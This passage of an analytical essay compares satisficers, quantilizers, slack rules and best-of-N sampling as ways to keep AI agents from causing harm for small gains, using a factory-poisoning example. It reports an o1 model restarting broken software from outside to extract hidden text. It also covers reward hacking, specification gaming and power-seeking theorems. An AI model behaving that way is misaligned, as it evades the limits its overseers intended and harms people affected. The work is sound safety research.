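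Sally could get the same result without rewriting herself by deciding in advance to refuse the first offer. Armstrong concluded that a satisficer able to commit to whole strategies would already behave like a maximizer in such cases. But no strategy in this game can achieve more than 9, so Sally's threshold leaves her no choice, like a threshold of 100.005 in the factory. With a threshold of 8.5, she could remain a satisficer.

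Yudkowsky also argues that developers wouldn't leave an easygoing AI alone. If OpenAI built one that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He thinks training AI to solve harder problems makes it more persistent. In his example from 2024, OpenAI's o1 model had to break into some software and retrieve a hidden text, but the software failed to start. The model found a way to start it from outside and made it print the text.

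The example supports his point about persistence, but it doesn't show that o1 was maximizing. A satisficer that couldn't reach its threshold without the text would have had the same reason to keep trying. Satisficing makes an agent less persistent only when the threshold is easy to reach.

### Limiting the utility instead

Armstrong's satisficer wants an expected total of at least 9 paperclips, so it is content once it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten. It would also accept a gamble with a 10^−100 chance of 10^101 paperclips, because the expected number is 10. Some commenters suggested putting the limit in the utility function instead. An agent whose utility stops rising at 9 paperclips would reject this gamble, because even a huge win would be worth only 9.

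This agent is still a maximizer, and like the agent that should make exactly 15 widgets, it gains by making its result more certain. Suppose the factory's utility stops rising at 99 units, and plan A carries a 1 in 10,000 chance that a traffic jam stops production altogether, which gives it an expected utility of 98.9901. If plan C removes that risk, its expected utility is 99, so the agent chooses plan C and poisons the village for a gain of 0.0099.

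Another commenter proposed an agent that aims to keep the expected number of paperclips between 8 and 11. This agent would have a reason not to become an ordinary maximizer, because a maximizer would make too many.

### Aiming for a range

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) develop a similar idea into an algorithm in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. The user states an aspiration, which is a range of acceptable values for the expected total of one or more measures. For example, the user might ask the agent to buy ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, for at most a euro each. The agent doesn't try to maximize any of these measures.

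When there is only one measure, the agent first calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it can reach from each situation. It then picks a candidate action by any rule the designer likes. If that action's expected total is above the target range, the agent finds another whose expected total is below it, and randomizes between the two so that the average falls within the range. After acting, it sets a new target range for its new situation and repeats the process.

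Suppose the user wants an average output of 90 units, and the factory can run at full speed for 100 units or at reduced speed for 50. The agent runs at full speed with probability 0.8, because 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90. No single run produces 90 units, but the agent still meets the target because it applies only to the average. Dima and colleagues prove that their agent meets any achievable target, but they assume that it has a correct model of a finite world in which no situation recurs.

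An upper limit partly answers Armstrong's objection. If the factory's range is 99 to 100.005 units, a maximizer that produces 100.01 would exceed it, so the agent can't do its job by handing control to that maximizer. Without an upper limit, the agent starts out as a satisficer, but Dima and colleagues note that its range can narrow over time and end below the maximum, so it avoids maximizing more often than a plain satisficer does. The agent might also go to extremes to make sure it stays within the range, but the user can ask for a limited probability of success, such as 95 per cent, instead of the highest possible.

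The range of 99 to 100.005 also excludes plan C, but only because its output is too high. A slightly wasteful version that produced 100.00 units would pass and make just as many people ill. Dima and colleagues therefore suggest using separate safety criteria to choose among acceptable actions. They mention picking at random as one safety measure, since "a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way." That is plausible if harmful actions are rare, but in the factory example at least half of the acceptable plans poison the village.

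One of their other criteria favours actions that resemble a default policy, perhaps learned from people. This would help if people normally treat the waste. Another is disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried. This might even favour plan C, because an empty road is more predictable than a busy one. To avoid replacing one thing to maximize with another, Dima and colleagues recommend making actions gradually less likely as they do worse on the criteria:

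P(action) ∝ e^(−β × weighted sum of the criteria)

Here a higher sum means a less safe action, and β sets how strongly the criteria affect the choice.

The user could also add the villagers' health as a second measure. An aspiration of 99 to 101 units of output, with at most a 0.1 per cent chance of illness, would leave only plan A. But somebody would have to think of the illness in advance.

The published tests concern computation rather than safety, and neither gave the agent a harmful plan to avoid. In simulations with one to eight measures, Dima and colleagues counted how many attempts the algorithm needed to find a set of policies from which it could build an acceptable one. The average over 1,000 runs was always below 2d + 1, where d is the number of measures. They also show a run on a small grid in which the agent's final target stayed within the original range.

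### Taking the least harmful of the nearly best plans

Another approach is to let the agent give up a little utility, called the slack, and use it to reduce harm. The agent finds the plan with the highest expected utility and keeps every plan that satisfies

EU(plan) ≥ EU(best plan) − slack

The agent then chooses the least harmful plan whose yield is within the slack of the best plan's. With a slack of 0.1, every factory plan that yields at least 99.91 qualifies, and plan A is the least harmful of them. With a slack of 0.005, plan A doesn't qualify, and the agent poisons the village. In general, the agent chooses a harmless plan whenever one falls short of the best yield by no more than the slack.

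*A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) gave an early version of this rule for AI agents. The agent puts its assigned task first and reducing side effects second, and the slack sets how far it may fall short of the best performance on the task. It learns a penalty for side effects after deployment, from human feedback or its own exploration. In a shorter paper, *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (2020), they report that the approach reduced side effects in three test domains.

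Later work extends the method to several agents. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) studies side effects that arise from interactions between agents, as when two factories each release an amount of waste that would be safe on its own. The agents learn by trial and error with human feedback, and there is a set limit on how much worse they may do on their own tasks to avoid side effects. In two test domains, they reduced side effects more than methods without cooperation did. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) reports that changing the policies of only some of the agents was enough to reduce side effects, in simulation and with mobile robots.

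Slack and a fixed threshold give different results when a harmful plan with a much higher yield becomes available. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that slack limits how far a result may fall below the best one, while a threshold sets the minimum acceptable result. Its example of slack is a traveller who will take at most 20 per cent longer than the fastest possible trip. Suppose the factory could produce 105 units by demolishing the village. A slack of 0.1 would then allow only plans that yield at least 104.9, which would rule out treating the waste. A fixed threshold of 99, combined with the same preference for the least harmful plan, would still select plan A. But there may be no plan that meets a fixed threshold, whereas some plan always falls within the slack.

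Many small gains can also add up to more than the slack. If the factory can hurt the villagers in 20 ways that each add 0.01 units to output, the best plan yields 100.20 units. With a slack of 0.1, the agent must still produce 100.10, so it has to cause at least ten of the harms. It would have avoided any one of them if that had been the only harm available. Designers could allow a slack of 0.1 for each decision separately, and the agent would then avoid all 20 harms at a total loss of 0.2 units. But over thousands of decisions, the total loss could become large.

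Within the slack, the size of the harm doesn't matter. The agent will give up 0.01 units to protect one villager as readily as to protect 200. If its utility function included a penalty for harm, it would compare the harm with the gain.

The rule still needs a measure of harm. If the measure leaves out illness, plans A, B and C look equally harmless, and the slack doesn't help the agent choose between them. Learning the measure from feedback makes designers less likely to overlook a harm altogether, but Saisubramanian and colleagues found that different kinds of feedback introduced different biases into what the agent identified as a side effect. In the factory, the truck drivers might never mention the village in their feedback. Learning by exploration can itself cause harm, because the agent might have to release some waste to discover that the waste makes people ill.

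### What Turner and Tadepalli proved

Turner and Tadepalli give another reason to doubt that satisficing makes an agent safe. They show that many ways of choosing, including satisficing, tend to favour actions that keep more options open, such as staying alive. They call this tendency power-seeking.

They illustrate it with the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose an agent assigns utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. There are six ways to do so, and two of them give death each of the three values:

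| Utility of death | Maximizer | Satisficer with a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Dies | Survives half the time |
| 5 | Survives | Survives half the time |
| 0 | Survives | Survives |

Averaged over the six ways, both agents survive two-thirds of the time. An agent that picked an outcome at random would survive just as often, because two of the three outcomes require staying alive.

The theorem generalizes this to cases where one group of outcomes contains n copies of a smaller group. If we swap any utility function's values among the outcomes in every possible way, the arrangements that make the agent favour the larger group outnumber those that make it favour the smaller one by at least n to one. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for any decision rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, which covers maximizers, satisficers, quantilizers and agents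 that minimize utility.

The result depends on how many outcomes each choice leaves open, not on the size of the margin. If the utilities in the Pac-Man example were 10.01, 10.00 and 0, the table would be the same. In the factory, plans A and C each lead to one outcome. Swapping their values would make a maximizer choose A instead of C, so the theorem gives no reason to expect poisoning more often than treatment. The theorem would matter if a harmful plan kept the AI running with a thousand possible outcomes ahead of it, while the harmless plan let its owners switch it off. Lowering the threshold wouldn't remove the resulting tendency to choose the harmful plan.

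The theorem also counts all arrangements of the values equally, but real developers don't assign values at random. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results don't prove that anyone will build AI that seeks power against human interests. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that theorems of this kind don't show that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. An agent can find power useful and still value other things more, just as most people could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank.

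Neither a slack rule with a separate measure of harm nor an aspiration-based agent that uses safety criteria depends only on expected utility, so the theorem doesn't cover them in general. They could still favour plans that keep the AI running, unless the measure of harm or the safety criteria count against doing so.

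## Does choosing at random among the best plans avoid the harm?

A satisficer that picks at random among acceptable plans gives each one the same chance, however strange. In 2015 MIRI announced the quantilizer, a design named by its researcher Jessica Taylor, who developed it. A quantilizer also picks at random but gives unusual plans a much smaller chance. It starts from a base distribution, such as the probability that a typical human would choose each plan.

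### How a quantilizer works

The agent follows three steps:

1. It ranks all plans by expected utility, from highest to lowest.
2. It goes down the list, adding up the plans' base probabilities, until the total reaches a set fraction q.
3. It picks at random from the plans it has counted, in proportion to their base probabilities.

If the last plan would take the total past q, the agent counts only as much of that plan's probability as it needs. Suppose the factory has three plans, and q = 0.01:

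| Plan | Output | Chance that a person picks it | Chance that the quantilizer picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: release the waste to clear the road | 100.01 | 0.01% | 1% |
| A: treat the waste | 100.00 | 59.99% | 99% |
| Treat the waste and run more slowly | 95.00 | 40% | 0% |

The top 1 per cent of the base distribution consists of 0.01 per cent from plan C and 0.99 per cent from plan A. Dividing both by q makes them add up to 1. A maximizer would always choose plan C.

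A plan above the cutoff gets its base probability divided by q, a plan at the cutoff gets at most that, and a plan below it gets nothing. So no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Adding up all the harmful plans gives

P(harm) ≤ p / q

where p is the probability of harm under the base distribution. The same reasoning applies to costs. If a plan's cost is never negative, the quantilizer's average cost is at most 1/q times the average cost of the base distribution, or 100 times when q = 0.01.

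A reader of *Explained Simply*, a short introduction to quantilizers, wondered whether a superintelligence could get around this by generating thousands of trivial variations on a dangerous plan. That would work against a satisficer that gives every plan on its own list an equal chance, but not against a quantilizer, because the base distribution fixes the probabilities in advance. Splitting plan C into a thousand versions would divide its 0.01 per cent probability equally among them.

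### Why the guarantee is hard to improve

Taylor also proved that quantilizing gets the most utility of any strategy that guarantees a given limit on average harm. Suppose designers require the agent's average harm to be at most 100 times that of the base distribution, however harmful particular plans turn out to be. The agent then can't make any plan more than 100 times as likely as it is in the base distribution, because all of the harm might come from that one plan. Within this limit, the agent gets the most utility by making plans 100 times as likely, starting with the highest-ranked, until their probabilities add up to 1. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 does this.

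The proof assumes that costs are never negative and that designers know nothing about them except their average under the base distribution. Designers who knew that illness was the danger could do better by forbidding plans that cause it.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines what happens when these assumptions fail. He splits the true value of a plan into the utility that the agent can calculate and a hidden part that the designer left out. If the hidden part is never positive, and people's plans lose at most k on average because of it, then

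average true value ≥ average utility of the chosen plans − k/q

The result changes if hidden effects can also be good. Suppose half of people's plans have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000, so the average is zero. If the harmful half happens to rank higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses only harmful plans and does 1,000 of harm each time. Carey proves that when hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only pure imitation of people has any guarantee. When they can be arbitrarily good but their harm is limited, either imitation or maximization has a better guarantee than anything in between.

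Carey's analysis also counts against some other mixtures of imitation and optimization. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum of utility and similarity to people still chooses one plan. If the possible plans form a continuum, any single plan has a base probability of zero, so people's behaviour puts no limit on its hidden harm.

### What happens to a gain of 0.01

In the three-plan example, harm reaches its upper limit of 1 per cent, even though plan C gains only 0.01 units, because no harmless plan scores higher. A real factory has many harmless plans whose outputs differ by much more than 0.01 units, and most of the top-ranked plans will be harmless.

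The effect of a small gain can be worked out from the definition with a few simple assumptions. Suppose that output follows a normal distribution under the base distribution, that one plan in 10,000 also poisons the village, and that poisoning adds b standard deviations to output whatever else the plan contains. With q = 0.01, a plan has to lie about 2.33 standard deviations above the average to qualify. Therefore

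P(harm) ≈ p × P(Z > 2.33 − b) / q

where Z is a standard normal number.

| Gain from poisoning, in standard deviations | Chance that the quantilizer poisons the village |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.03 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 9 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 75 in 10,000 |
| Very large | 100 in 10,000 |

Under these assumptions, every harmless plan has a harmful twin that scores slightly higher, so a maximizer always does harm. With a quantilizer, the small gain barely raises the chance of harm, so it poisons the village hardly more often than people do.

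But the gain has to be small compared with the spread of the other plans. If ordinary plans had a standard deviation of only 0.001 units, a gain of 0.01 would be ten standard deviations, and the chance of harm would be close to 1 per cent.

The size of q also matters. As q approaches zero, the quantilizer becomes a maximizer restricted to plans that the base distribution includes. Suppose people choose evenly among 1,000 versions of the factory's plan, each with a harmful twin that they choose once for every 10,000 times they choose the original. If the versions' scores differ by much more than 0.01, the highest-scoring plan is the twin of the best version, which has a base probability of about 1 in 10 million. The chance of harm stays near 1 in 10,000 until q falls below 1 in 1,000, where the agent considers only the best version and its twin. It then rises to 1 per cent when q is 1 in 100,000,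 10 per cent when q is 1 in 1 million and 100 per cent when q is 1 in 10 million.

A designer who doesn't know how much a plan would gain from poisoning has to rely on the guarantee, which is far more pessimistic. Suppose each poisoning does hidden harm equivalent to losing 1,000 standard deviations of output. One plan in 10,000 involves poisoning, so the average hidden harm per plan is k = 0.1 standard deviations. The table gives values relative to the average plan's output.

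| q | Average output of the chosen plans | Guaranteed true value | True value if poisoning adds only 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.65 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | −7.3 | 2.56 |

With these numbers, the guarantee is best when q is about 0.2, which means choosing at random from the top fifth of people's plans. A designer who was sure that harm brings only tiny gains could safely use a much smaller q, but would probably also know enough about the harm to exclude it.

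Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, suggests choosing q by measuring how reliable the agent's utility function is. Designers would test the function on ordinary plans it hadn't learned from, work out a limit on its average error, and let the agent optimize harder as that limit falls. The best strategy in his version sometimes differs from a quantilizer by also leaving out the very highest-scoring plans, because their utility estimates are too noisy. A reader of *Explained Simply* similarly suggested drawing from the 85th to the 95th percentile. Another replied that in most cases that range will contain bad plans too. This is clearly true in the factory, because a gain of 0.01 leaves harmful twins spread over the whole ranking.

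### When the limit on harm gives little protection

If people often cause the harm, the quantilizer will too. Suppose half of the plans in the base distribution involve dumping waste. Dividing that half by q = 0.01 gives an upper limit on the quantilizer's chance of dumping, but the limit is far above 100 per cent and so rules nothing out. If dumping brings a gain of 0.01 standard deviations, the quantilizer would dump about 51 per cent of the time.

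The chance of harm also grows with the number of choices. An agent that imitates people in 10,000 independent choices, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, has about a 63 per cent chance of doing harm at least once. Quantilizing when harm brings the small gain raises this only to 64 per cent, so most of the risk comes from imitating people so many times. If harm brought a large gain and every choice reached the limit of 1 per cent, the chance would reach 63 per cent after 100 choices.

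The problem is worse when choices cause harm only in combination. Suppose the villagers fall ill only if the factory dumps waste ten days in a row, and people dump at random on one day in ten. The chance of ten days of dumping in a row is then one in ten billion. Now suppose that dumping always scores slightly higher and the agent quantilizes each day separately with q = 0.1. The top tenth of each day's distribution contains only dumping, so the agent dumps every day and the villagers are certain to fall ill. If it quantilized over whole ten-day plans instead, the chance of illness would be at most one in a billion. Gillen recommends choosing actions one at a time from the distribution for the whole plan, taking earlier choices into account, but someone still has to decide how long a plan lasts.

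*The murderous shortcut* (Kwa, 2024) shows that a long plan can also be dangerous. In its example, an AI has to build a tower of N Lego bricks in a row with a person present. At each step it can place a normal brick, place a wobbly brick, do nothing, or kill the person and place a normal brick. It normally chooses each kind of brick a quarter of the time and kills with a probability of only 10⁻²⁰. Kwa then considers only the sequences that complete the tower, much as a quantilizer considers only plans above a cutoff.

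If wobbly bricks are acceptable, killing the person is just another way to place a brick, and the person will probably survive until the number of bricks, N, is around 10²⁰. But if the person knocks the tower over whenever it contains a wobbly brick, every brick must be normal while the person is alive. Once the person is dead, either kind will do, which doubles the number of ways to succeed at each later step. The odds that a successful sequence includes killing are then roughly 4 × 10⁻²⁰ × 2^N, or about 1,500 to 1 at 75 bricks.

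This doesn't contradict Taylor's guarantee. Random actions almost never complete a tower of 75 bricks, so the successful sequences make up a tiny fraction q of the base distribution, and p/q is far above 1. Plan C resembles the first version of the game, because a clear road helps by a small fixed amount. Harm that keeps making later steps easier resembles the second, and even an extremely low base probability won't prevent it for long. Kwa calls the assumptions unrealistic and presents the result as interesting rather than directly concerning.

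Limiting how often harm happens also doesn't limit how severe it is. A 1 per cent chance of killing everyone is intolerable, even if a 1 per cent chance of poisoning one village may sometimes be tolerable. Taylor's guarantee does cover severity, because it limits the average harm. But that requires knowing the average harm of people's plans, and very rare disasters can dominate that average. If one plan in a billion caused a trillion units of harm, the average would be 1,000 units, and at q = 0.01 the guarantee would allow an average of 100,000. A sample of a million plans would almost certainly not include one of these disastrous plans.

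A quantilizer might build a maximizer, as a satisficer might. MIRI points out that a quantilizer has some protection against this, because putting a maximizer in charge may be a good way to reach a threshold but not a good way to quantilize. If people hardly ever hand control to a maximizer, a quantilizer will seldom do it either. Gillen still regards the possibility as a weakness and would add a penalty for plans that gain much more power than expected.

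### Tests on three games

Carey tested quantilizers on three games in which the score given to the agent differed from the true score, the one he cared about. In Mountain Car, the agent should drive from a valley to a finishing line, but it was rewarded for being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should travel forward, but it was rewarded for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the agent got the ordinary score, but the true score also penalized trapping the ball between two bumpers, which earns points indefinitely. The agents learned from 901 recordings of people playing Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball.

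The maximizers exploited the flawed score in all three games. One parked on the right-hand hill, one leaned over and fell, and one trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers on the true score every time.

The quantilizers compared less well with agents that imitated all of the recordings. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, but larger values of q made little difference. In Mountain Car and pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory suggests the opposite pattern, since pinball was the only game in which hidden effects could never be good and the guarantee applied.

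Carey notes that the agents had only samples from the base distribution and learned an approximation of the top fraction. With 380 recordings, the top 1 per cent is about four games, which isn't much to learn from. The games also offered large rewards for exploiting the flaw, so they don't test cases where an agent does harm for a very small gain.

### Building a quantilizer from a language model

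One could obtain a base distribution by training a language model on human writing and asking it how a good person would carry out a task. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn (2022) doubts that a quantilizer built this way would help much. With few samples, the agent is about as capable as a person, and so probably safe but not very useful. Drawing more samples and keeping the best makes the agent more capable by making unusual answers more likely, which weakens the guarantee by the same amount.

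Jermyn also thinks the unusual answers could be dangerous, because a model asked to write as a brilliant biologist might instead write as a deceptive AI pretending to be one. Such an answer could be very rare among ordinary samples but common among the highest-scoring ones. Even the ordinary samples might imitate the wrong person, since someone who isn't good may sincerely believe they are.

He also objects to the computing power required. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 needs about 100 samples for each answer, and this narrows the options by a factor of 100, which is less than halving them seven times. Training a larger model for longer might be a better use of the same computing power.

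A commenter replied that quantilizers are supposed to be safer than other optimizers, not safer than the model they start from. The commenter worried less about selection reducing safety than about the base distribution being unsafe to begin with. The base distribution matters more for the village, because a gain of 0.01 is too small for selection to make poisoning much more likely. The villagers' safety depends almost entirely on how often the model proposes poisoning them before selection.

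### Taking the best of N samples

Developers already use a simpler method called best-of-N sampling. A model writes N answers, another model scores them, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. An answer can win only if it is among the N drawn, and the chance of that is at most N times its base probability. Best-of-100 can therefore make an answer at most 100 times as likely as it was under the base model, which is the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

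Unlike the other method, best-of-100 has no cutoff. About 37 per cent of the time, none of its draws comes from the top 1 per cent, so it returns a lower-scoring plan. This difference barely changes the risk to the village. If scores are normally distributed and poisoning raises a plan's score by 0.01 standard deviations, best-of-100 also chooses a poisoning plan about 1.03 times in 10,000. If poisoning plans always scored highest, it would choose one just under 1 per cent of the time.

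The main danger is the optimizer's curse. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, true quality either moves steadily in one direction or reverses exactly once as the number of samples, N, grows. They worry about the case where quality improves at first and then declines while the score continues to rise.

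In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues had a small language model write 60,000 answers to a prompt. They scored most of the answers correctly but reversed the scores among the top few per cent, so that higher-scoring answers there were worse. True quality eventually fell as N increased. In another experiment, they trained small scoring models to imitate the preferences of an established one, sometimes with noise in a quarter of the preference labels. They tested these models on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each, and in some runs quality again rose and then fell.

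The same thing happens in the factory if poisoning brings a large gain. With the earlier numbers, if poisoned plans always score highest, true value peaks at N = 6 and falls to about −7 at N = 100. If poisoning adds only 0.01, true value is still rising at N = 100, because selection hardly changes how often the village gets poisoned. This kind of over-optimization occurs only when errors raise an answer's score well above the others.

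Khalaf and colleagues reduce the problem by stopping at a smaller N or by selecting less strictly. Their softer version of best-of-N draws N answers and applies the exponential rule only to that sample, picking each answer with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). When the score was reversed for the top 5 per cent of answers, a well-chosen λ gave about 10 per cent more true quality than ordinary best-of-N from around N = 50. When the scores always conflicted with true quality, the best choice was not to select at all.

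Finding the right setting requires first measuring true quality on a sample of plans. If only one factory plan in 10,000 involves poisoning, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no such plan, so the measurement would probably miss the harm.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes a pessimistic version of best-of-N based on Random Network Distillation, which uses a neural network's prediction errors to detect unfamiliar inputs. The paper proves that this version improves on ordinary best-of-N in a simplified mathematical model, but says the model isn't meant to describe language models realistically. Like the rule that subtracts a standard error from each estimate, this method would protect the village only if poisoning it were unusual.

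### Is the harm still a means if chance decides?

A maximizer chooses plan C over plan A because of the illness, which makes the illness a means to its goal. Suppose a satisficer with a threshold of 99 units accepts both plans, tosses a coin and gets plan C. It chose C over A because of the coin toss, not the 0.01 units. But the illness still clears the road and adds to output.

There is a fairly good argument that harm in a randomly chosen plan is still a means. Suppose a burglar can get into a house by picking the lock or by threatening the guard. Both would work, so he tosses a coin, which selects the threat. He clearly uses the threat as a means of getting in, even though it has no advantage over picking the lock. So harm can be a means even when it doesn't explain why the agent chose one plan over another.

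The burglar's plan, however, depends on the threat, since he would be left outside if the guard ignored it. The satisficer's plan doesn't depend on the illness. The agent was after an acceptable output, and if every villager stayed healthy, output would be 100.00, still well above 99. The agent also has no reason to stop a doctor from curing the villagers. On this view, which fits the agent's goal better, the illness is a useful side effect, and poisoning the village is reckless.

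If the threshold is instead 100.005, Plan C qualifies only because the villagers are ill, so the agent has as much reason as a maximizer to keep them ill enough to stay above the threshold. The illness adds 0.01 units in both cases, but a satisficer's reason to maintain it depends on whether the plan would have qualified without it.

Ward and colleagues' definition of intention, applied unchanged, gives a different answer for the lower threshold. It compares only the two plans' output, so the illness counts as intended, just as it does for a maximizer. But their behavioural test wouldn't detect this, because the satisficer would keep tossing its coin even if the illness were certain. The proof that the definition and the test agree assumes an agent that chooses optimally, which a satisficer doesn't. If the definition instead asked whether the other plan is acceptable, plan A would qualify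 without any guarantee of the illness, so the illness would no longer count as intended.

A quantilizer is harder to classify because its cutoff comes from a ranking in which every hundredth of a unit counts, so someone could argue that it cautiously pursues more output and uses the illness as one of its means. But in the normal-distribution example, about 97 of every 100 poisonous plans it chose would have made the cutoff even if the villagers had stayed healthy. Chance explains those choices, as it does with the satisficer. In the other three, the illness lifted the plan over the cutoff, so it is reasonable to call the illness a means.

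The agent's later behavior supports the same division. Suppose a doctor arrives whom people would turn away once in 10,000 times, and turning the doctor away would again add 0.01 standard deviations to output. A maximizer would always do it, while the quantilizer would do it about 1.03 times in 10,000, so the quantilizer shows almost no sign of working to keep the villagers ill.

A plan drawn at random may still have been designed to cause harm. A person who released the waste to empty the road might also have planned to keep doctors out, and a quantilizer that draws this person's whole plan will carry out both parts. It then acts much like an agent that intended the illness, even though it selected the plan by chance.
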